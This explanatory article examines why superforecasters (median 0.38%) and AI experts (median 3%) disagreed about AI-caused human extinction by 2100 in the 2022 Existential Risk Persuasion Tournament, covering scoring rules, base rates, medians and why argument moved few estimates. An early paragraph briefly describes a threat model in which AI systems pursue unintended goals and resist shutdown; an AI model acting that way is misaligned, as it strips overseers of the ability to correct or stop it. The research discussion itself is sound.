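# Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI

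## Forecasters, experts and the probability of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert's estimate was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

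FRI called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. FRI identified the AI experts among the participants by their publications and work history. The two numbers come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI. All of them stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022.

The claim they were judging is roughly that developers may build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and that these systems could cause human extinction. The systems could end up with goals that nobody intended, and then resist shutdown or use up resources that people need to live. People could also use the systems to make weapons that were previously out of reach, such as engineered pathogens. Either of these could kill everyone if it went far enough.

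### Where superforecasters come from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking people who forecast for a living to make numerical forecasts of political and economic events. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions.

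In the results Tetlock published in 2005, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a mechanical rule that always predicted more of the same (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. The experts Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere and readily called things certain or impossible, did worse than chance. The "foxes", who mixed methods and hedged, did modestly better than chance. Formal statistical models beat both groups. Gardner and Tetlock write that further knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers. Much of the case for trusting generalists over specialists comes from this finding, which is about forecasts in politics and economics.

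The experts in that study had no particular reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was nothing to win. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

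The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree and complete two hours of tests. A typical forecasting question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that after the first year the top 2%, sixty people, were put into five elite teams of twelve and became the first superforecasters.

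Several specialists whom the project consulted expected the sixty superforecasters to do worse in the second year. If luck had put them on top in the first year, their results should then have fallen back towards the average. Instead, they beat every other group in the study by a wide margin, which is good evidence of skill. It is less clear how much of the margin came from individual ability, because they had also received a flattering label and unusually able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues say they do not know how well the same people would have done without the label.

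The limits of this record matter as much as its quality in a dispute about AI and the year 2100. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. When the XPT forecasters submitted their final forecasts, the end of 2100 was about 280 times as far away as that average. The superforecasters in this study also outscored other volunteers, not specialists, so the result does not by itself show that generalists forecast better than specialists in the specialists' own fields.

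### Scoring a probability

A 90% forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. Researchers grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened, and average the scores over many questions.

IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the truth (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if not) for each possible outcome. A 90% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

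On that scale, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters averaged 0.25 on forecasts made in the first week of a question, against 0.38 to 0.46 in the other groups. In the last week before a question closed, they averaged 0.07, against 0.16 to 0.26. The superforecasters were better at every stage, but they too were less accurate when the outcome was further away. A few months out, their error was as large as that of untrained volunteers working alone in the final week.

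Statisticians call this rule "proper" because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, their expected score is 2*p*(1 − *f*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*f*². The slope of this score with respect to *f* is 4(*f* − *p*), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. The same 90% forecast scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if the event occurs and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if it does not. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, the Brier penalty is 2, which the forecaster can make up for on later questions, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Karger,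 Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for questions about human extinction for this reason, and because it is more sensitive to differences among very small probabilities.

Neither formula can be applied to the 3% or the 0.38% yet, because both require a known outcome. If extinction occurred, hardly anyone would be left to apply them.

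Humanity's survival to 2101 would do little to settle which forecast was better. The expert median implied a 97% chance of survival and the superforecaster median 99.62%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasts would end at about 51 to 49 in the superforecasters' favor. The superforecaster median would earn the better logarithmic score, −0.004 against −0.030, but any lower forecast of extinction scores better if humanity survives. Tournaments can distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones because they pool hundreds of questions, whereas extinction is a single question.

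Researchers therefore look for indirect measures of accuracy. One is to score the same people on related questions that resolve soon. The XPT included many of these, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Another is to ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, which can be checked within days. Skill at this is called intersubjective accuracy. A forecaster can predict the others' answers perfectly even when those answers are wrong. Karger and colleagues favor the method but call it a silver standard and advise caution in using it as a proxy for accuracy about events.

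### Base rates and the two views

To estimate the probability of an event such as human extinction, forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If prime ministers in some country last two years on average, the chance that one of them leaves within any given three months is about one in eight. Starting from such a frequency is called taking the outside view. The inside view works from the particulars of the case, such as a quarrelling coalition or a budget vote next week.

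The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes first and only then the information specific to the event, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists the outside view, which is the use of reference classes, among the practices that were associated with accuracy.

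Forecasters can use the outside view badly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) imagines poor forecasters asked about war between the two Koreas. One reasons that North Korea is "pretty crazy" and says 90%. Another reasons that war is rare these days and says 10%. The second answer is as much a gut reaction as the first, though it sounds more sober, because the forecaster has not counted anything or asked whether wars in general are the right comparison.

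An estimate of the probability of human extinction depends mostly on which other events one compares it to. Human extinction has never happened, so its own frequency is no guide, and some philosophers and economists have doubted that one-off events can have probabilities at all. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that any probability depends on how one defines the class of similar events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's 2023 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues of people who disagreed about AI risk, found that skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which they took to make a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned side relied on what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

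The history of technology and the history of mammoths are both outside views, so the disagreement is not simply that superforecasters use base rates and AI experts ignore them. Deciding to start from the base rate doesn't settle which history to use. The concerned participants did, however, also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

### What a median leaves out

The headline figures are medians, meaning the middle forecast when all the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. Researchers prefer the median to the average because a few extreme answers can swamp an average when most answers are tiny. If five people forecast 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 50%, the median is 0.4%, but the average is 10.5%, nearly all of which comes from the 50% forecast.

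The median is a good summary if one wants to know what a typical member of the group believes. It doesn't reflect the view of someone who puts the risk at 50%, who may be a crank or the only one who has understood the problem. The two groups' estimates can also overlap a great deal, even with medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, so some experts may give a lower estimate than the typical superforecaster.

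The median of a small group also depends on who responds. After the tournament, FRI sent participants a further survey, and Hadshar gives the original extinction forecasts of those who answered it. Their medians were 2% instead of 3% for the 21 AI experts, and 0.225% instead of 0.38% for the 78 superforecasters. These differences reflect who answered the survey, not changes in anyone's forecast. The experts' median is still roughly nine times the superforecasters', but the exact figures of 3% and 0.38% deserve more caution than they usually get.

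A median also doesn't show how unsure each person was. Some readers took the narrow confidence intervals around the tournament's medians as a sign that the forecasters were confident. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explained that the intervals concern what the median member of the group would say, not each forecaster's own uncertainty.

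### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

People who quote figures on AI risk often conflate very different outcomes. FRI's two studies used three definitions. The last column of the table applies each to the same imaginary disaster that kills all but 800,000 people within a year.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Would the disaster count? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (XPT) | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Yes |
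| Extinction (XPT) | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | No |
| Existential catastrophe (2023 study) | Extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below 1 million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars | Only if humanity fails to recover for a million years |

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. The superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38% and catastrophe from AI at 2.13%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI covers a still broader outcome, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which could include a future in which people live on but have permanently lost control of their affairs. His estimate also runs to 2120. It is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but an unknown part of that gap comes from the difference between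 the questions.

Differences in dates and conditions also make estimates hard to compare. Some published estimates cover only the period to 2070, and others assume that human-level AI already exists. Estimates differ, too, in whether they cover AI alone or every cause of extinction. The XPT medians for extinction from any cause were 6% among experts from all the tournament's fields and 1% among superforecasters. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, at one point mistakenly recalls these as the forecasts for AI.

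## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the XPT. Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of Ord's estimates of the risks to humanity. Many people quoted the table because they had nothing better. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger describes looking for a systematic survey and finding a hurried conference poll and a few policy reports. Definitions of an AI disaster in this literature ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The organizers spent about six months writing their own definitions.

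The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited superforecasters and subject experts to work in teams on threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war. Forecast horizons ranged from under three years to more than thirty.

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Two of FRI's write-ups, the text of Hadshar's post and the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, swap these two numbers. A companion post that Bridget Williams wrote with FRI gives the numbers used here, which must be right because Hadshar's results table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

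Two analysts classified the applicants independently. When they disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion, according to a footnote in the tournament report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. About thirty of the experts specialized in AI, and Karger recalls only about ten who specialized in nuclear risk. Others worked on biological or climate risks, or on existential risk in general.

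An "AI expert" in this sense need not build AI systems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, did not notice anyone among the participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes McCluskey's account at length. But McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his account is weak evidence about the thirty AI experts as a whole.

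### Four stages and two kinds of payment

Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. FRI then formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts from all the fields, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

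FRI paid participants for persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions about the near future, FRI could wait for the outcome and reward accuracy. For dates after 2030, it rewarded intersubjective accuracy instead, using a method it calls reciprocal scoring, which gave higher scores to participants who more closely predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts.

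The payment rewarded participants for predicting other people's estimates for 2100, and their own estimates did not affect it. Suppose a participant privately put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, but guessed that the median superforecaster would say 0.4% and the median expert 3%. That participant would have scored very well, and someone who made the same guesses but privately believed 0.01% would have scored exactly the same.

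This answers the common suspicion that forecasters have a reason to give low estimates because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world. Astral Codex Ten rejects that suspicion, partly because most of the money rewarded other things, and adds that at some point one has to trust people with good track records to report what they think. Hadshar counts the incentives as an advantage of the XPT over ordinary surveys. They probably did make people work harder, but the 3% and 0.38% estimates are still unpaid statements of belief.

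Everyone had to answer the main questions about risk. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run and the future of democracy, and some volunteered to answer all 45. McCluskey counts 59 questions in total, of which the organizers assigned at least 15 to each person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, probably because it treats each date within a question as a separate item.

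### What the questions counted as a disaster

For the AI extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Out of eight billion people, 5,000 is about one in 1.6 million. A catastrophe might therefore not count if a few island communities survived it.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. Alexander points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed around a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

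Neither question covers an outcome in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems but most people survive, although many who worry about AI fear that too.

FRI kept the question about engineered pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried about information hazards: open discussion of how a pathogen might kill billions could help somebody make one. FRI instead asked the question once, in the survey it sent to participants afterwards, so those answers did not go through the four stages of discussion.

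### The estimates for AI

Hadshar gives these medians for the two groups. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
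| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups' forecasts of extinction risk are closest, in relative terms, for 2100, the year used in the widely quoted comparison. For 2030, the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters'. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Of the extinction risk they see before 2100, superforecasters place over 90% after 2050, while AI experts place a little over 60% there. The ratios for 2030 deserve some suspicion, because the superforecasters' median is one in a million and few people have any feel for the difference between that and one in a hundred thousand.

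Individual forecasts varied far more than the medians suggest. At the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 at 21.9%, and at least one other put it at zero, according to FRI's reply to a reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A forecast of exactly zero is hard to defend for any logically possible event, though the forecaster may have meant only that the chance was negligible.

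Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the gap between the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from any cause, 1%, and the experts', 6%. A reader of FRI's announcement worked out how wide the 95% confidence intervals around the medians were. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for experts answering about their own field or another, and five times for specialists in existential risk generally. The interval around the superforecasters' 1% therefore can't extend above about 2%, and the interval around the experts' 6% can't extend below about 2%. The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI is less certain because there were only 29 of them.

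The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The medians for AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. The groups were much further apart on economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger regards this as a key to the disagreement about risk, because one can expect very capable machines and still expect the economy to absorb them slowly.

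FRI's later survey gives some support to Karger's reading. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. When participants were asked to assume a year of 15% growth by 2070 instead, the medians were 1% and 3%, so the experts' figure was only three times as high. The expert medians come from 23 people at most, so the difference between these ratios may not mean much.

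The superforecasters in that survey put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. Multiplying this by their 1% gives 0.13%, a little over half of their 0.225%. Medians can't strictly be multiplied this way, but the result suggests that their estimate was low both because they doubted AGI would arrive by 2070 and because they thought humanity would very probably survive if it did.

### AI beside the other risks

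*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Whether AI stands out depends on how one measures the gap between two small probabilities.

The table below compares the superforecasters with experts in each field, or with experts from all fields when the question covers every cause. The superforecasters' figures come from Hadshar. The nuclear experts' 0.55% estimate for extinction comes from a reader's comment under FRI's announcement, and Karger rounds it to 0.5%. Their 8% estimate for catastrophe comes from the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023).

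| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction, non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
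| Catastrophe, any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear war. But the ratios are nearly the same, since the higher estimate is about 7.9 times the lower one (0.38%) for AI and 7.4 times the lower one (0.074%) for nuclear war. The gap in points is larger for AI almost entirely because both groups think AI is more likely to cause extinction.

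For catastrophe, AI does stand out when the forecasts are compared as ratios. The AI experts' figure was 5.6 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' figure was only twice as high. FRI said in its announcement that the two groups were most similar on nuclear war. Among the man-made risks in the table, that is true for catastrophe but hardly for extinction.

The similar ratios for extinction hide two different disagreements. If extinction happens quickly enough to count as a catastrophe too, its probability is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough figure for the second step. For AI it is 18% among superforecasters and 25% among experts, which is not far apart. For nuclear war it is about 2% and 7%. The ratios then break down like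 this:

- AI: 5.6 (catastrophe) × 1.4 (from catastrophe to extinction) = 7.9
- Nuclear war: 2 (catastrophe) × 3.7 (from catastrophe to extinction) = 7.4

AI experts and superforecasters therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, while nuclear experts and superforecasters disagree more about whether anyone would survive a nuclear catastrophe. The nuclear figures rest on about ten experts, and dividing one median by another is crude, so the results are only rough. But experts and superforecasters both thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. One reason, Alexander suggests, is that an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

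Which measure matters depends on the decision. With eight billion people alive, a policy that cut the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its present size would prevent 2.4 million deaths on average if the experts are right, and about 300,000 if the superforecasters are. The value of the policy differs by the same ratio as the forecasts. But a government that only wanted to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would need to know whether it was already below that level. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is below it, while the experts' 12% is well above it.

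Superforecasters and Ord rank the risks from engineered pathogens and nuclear war in opposite orders. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%, and they consider nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord considers existential catastrophe about thirty times as likely from engineered pathogens as from nuclear war. His broader definition applies to both risks, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal by itself.

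Experts did not give higher numbers than superforecasters for every disaster. The two groups gave almost identical estimates for non-human causes, such as asteroid impacts. Karger notes that this is also where forecasters can best estimate a base rate, because they have millions of years of evidence. Alexander found the same pattern in the questions on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. But FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks. A general sense of how fragile the world is may therefore influence estimates where the historical record doesn't settle the question.

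The superforecasters' extinction estimates are also only loosely consistent. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, but they gave 1% when FRI asked about extinction from any cause. The catastrophe estimates are much closer, with medians that add up to 8% against a stated 9.05%. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Still, a twofold discrepancy within one group is a reason not to rely on the second digit of 0.38%.

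The two groups disagreed about probability but had similar priorities. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share in both cases. FRI also asked how they would allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second on this question. Hadshar writes that superforecasters may have thought AI was underfunded relative to what was already being spent, even though they would spend more on nuclear risk overall.

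### Two selected groups in the autumn of 2022

Everyone answered the same questions in the same months, so differences in definitions or dates cannot explain the gap. The groups differed in knowledge, in tested forecasting skill and probably in their existing beliefs about AI, and comparing their medians cannot show how much each difference contributed. The experts were also not a random sample of their professions.

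The tournament's four stages cannot fully isolate the effect of argument on the estimates. Few estimates changed much, and where the experts' estimates did, Karger acknowledges that news during those months could have been the cause.

Karger warns against settling on a figure between 0.38% and 3%, because both groups could be too high or both too low. Researchers have little evidence on how well anyone forecasts events this improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the shorter-range questions that have resolved, and reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

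The October 2022 deadline also fell a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Alexander calculated that a proportional rise would raise the XPT superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%, but doubted they would move that far. Most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so news that it might come sooner did not affect their main disagreement, which was about what would happen once it arrived. When FRI followed up with a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their original numbers.

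## Why four months of argument moved few estimates

At the first stage of the XPT, before participants had seen each other's forecasts, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. Karger gives these figures in Rodriguez and Harris's interview. Both medians had fallen by the end of the tournament.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | First stage | Final |
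|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap in percentage points halved because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, though it should have risen if the experts had been persuading them.

Karger hesitates to call even this convergence. The p-value is under 0.05, so chance alone would produce a change this large less than one time in twenty. But the calculation assumes that people forecast independently, and these people had spent months reading their teammates' arguments. Also, many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger saw some narrowing on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause, but calls the persuasion overall "largely a wash". FRI couldn't measure convergence on the 45 shorter-range questions because it had too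 few forecasts from the start of the tournament to compare with the final ones.

### How far a Bayesian would have moved

A Bayesian starts from a prior, which is the probability they give a claim before seeing new evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate of the claim's probability unchanged.

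Another competent person's estimate is evidence too. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have never exchanged the facts behind them. XPT participants exchanged reasons as well as numbers. If the two groups had trusted each other's judgment as much as their own, a natural compromise would have been about 1.8%, which is midway between 0.5% and 6% in log odds and more than triple the superforecasters' estimate.

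### Agreement about the near future

FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third. Although the two groups disagreed greatly about whether AI would kill everyone, Karger says their median forecasts on questions about the next few years hardly differed.

According to a passage of the tournament report reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, AI experts and superforecasters differed little or not at all on how well AI would do by 2030 on three standard tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. They differed somewhat more over when AI would reach certain abilities.

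In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that the participants who believed most strongly in the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

People's estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war and pathogens may be correlated because some people have a general sense that the world is fragile. Karger points out that a sound argument could also produce the correlation. If advanced AI makes it easier to build pathogens or start a nuclear war, anyone who expects such AI soon should raise all three estimates. Karger doesn't think the tournament can distinguish between these explanations.

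### Predicting the other forecasters

To measure intersubjective accuracy, FRI asked participants to estimate each long-range risk themselves and to predict the estimates superforecasters and experts would give. Participants couldn't see those groups' forecasts.

Karger and colleagues argued in their 2022 report that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback about accuracy comes slowly. Few people would work harder today for $10 paid in 2100. Asking people to predict the answers of a group of careful forecasters avoids the wait. If those forecasters are trying to find the truth, one good way to predict their answers is to look for the truth too. The choice of group matters because, Karger says, someone predicting what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might do best to answer 50%.

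Karger and collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with checkable answers. A third gave forecasts with no incentive for accuracy, a third earned more the closer they came to the truth, and the rest earned more the closer they came to superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without. This is good evidence for the method on questions that superforecasters answer well, but questions about AI in 2100 may not be among them.

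The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants with better intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who scored best on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

This may be weaker evidence for the lower estimates than it appears, because the measure may partly favor people who hold the majority view. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose a group's true median is 0.4%, and everyone guesses a number halfway between their own estimate and the truth. A participant who believes 10% will guess 5.2% and miss by 4.8 percentage points. A participant who believes 0.001% will guess about 0.2% and miss by only 0.2 points. Both make the same mistake, but the second appears to understand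 the group far better. An estimate can be at most 0.4 points below a median of 0.4% but almost 100 points above it, so a score based on percentage points tends to favor low forecasters.

The same habit would lead worried participants to overestimate how worried others were. It should also lead unworried participants to underestimate others' worry, although these underestimates would be hard to notice when measured in percentage points.

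When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-range questions, it found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of risk, but those best at predicting events did not. This is a strong reason not to use intersubjective accuracy to judge whose estimates of the risk are closer to the truth.

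### Looking for confirmation when nobody will check

Karger and colleagues write in the journal article that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians working methodically through the evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were "boundedly rational", with limited time and attention and a reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to look for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. The risk of an embarrassing mistake limits this habit on questions that resolve next year, but that risk almost disappears on questions about 2100. This would explain why the most worried participants made extreme forecasts only on long-range questions.

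The prizes did little to counteract the habit because they gave participants a financial reason to argue well but not to revise their own estimates for 2100.

If this explanation is right, it should apply to superforecasters too, since nobody will be able to embarrass them over their forecasts for 2100 either. The experts' estimate also isn't obviously the more extreme one. In odds, the experts' 3% is about 1 to 32, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 to 262, which is much further from an even chance.

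Some anecdotes suggest that the skeptics also dismissed evidence too quickly. Karger recalls exchanges that made no progress, in which experts based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters replied that this was just one random philosopher's opinion. McCluskey couldn't get superforecasters who suspected that AI was mostly hype to look closely at the reasons for thinking otherwise. These anecdotes don't establish bias, since it can be reasonable to ask for the evidence behind a philosopher's number before adopting it. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, blamed both sides and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

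The forecasts of extinction itself fit poorly with the idea that people forecast more carefully when they expect feedback. If they did, one might expect the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians to be smallest for 2030, the nearest date, but it was largest for that date. However, survival to 2030 will be little evidence against an expert's estimate of a 0.02% risk, so even the nearest date may offer too little feedback to matter.

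### Different priors could look the same

People who reasoned well from different priors could have produced much of the same data. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve when you can see only the beginning. Suppose one forecaster expects a measure of AI's effects, now at 100, to grow by 10% a year, and another expects it to rise by 10 points a year. Their predictions are 121 and 120 for two years from now, but about 169,000 and 880 for 78 years from now, the time from 2022 to 2100. They can differ this much about 2100 without either having ignored any evidence.

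Different priors could also explain why the gap halved in percentage points. If both groups hear the same news and agree on what it means, Bayes's rule multiplies their odds by the same number. News that halved everyone's odds would have taken the experts from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would have shrunk from 5.5 points to 2.8 without either group persuading the other. The superforecasters' median fell by less than half, so different priors can't fully explain the change, but a shrinking gap is still weak evidence of persuasion.

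People with different priors can keep disagreeing without being irrational, because Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Overestimating how many others share their view isn't necessarily irrational either, because their own reaction to an argument is some evidence of how others will react.

People who already know the arguments have less reason to change their estimates when they hear them again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised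 theirs, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the changes may not last.

The XPT doesn't match this pattern well. Its AI experts presumably knew the arguments best, yet their median halved. Alexander thinks many participants had hardly encountered the case for extinction from AI before, but the superforecasters' median barely changed, and it moved in the opposite direction from the Harvard newcomers' estimates. The superforecasters may have found the arguments weak, or may never have heard them properly.

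### What participants remember

Several participants found it hard to have a proper argument on the tournament's platform. Damien Laird had often changed views in conversation, but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Laird kept wanting to set up calls and a chat server to uncover the assumptions behind the disagreements.

Another participant wrote in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of the details. One initial forecast about pandemics had taken them about 90 minutes. Their team had a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes looked hastily written. The participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

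In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, McCluskey complains that the discussion was spread over too many questions. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on when AGI would become dangerous if its goals didn't match people's, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement concerned how powerful AI would become this century.

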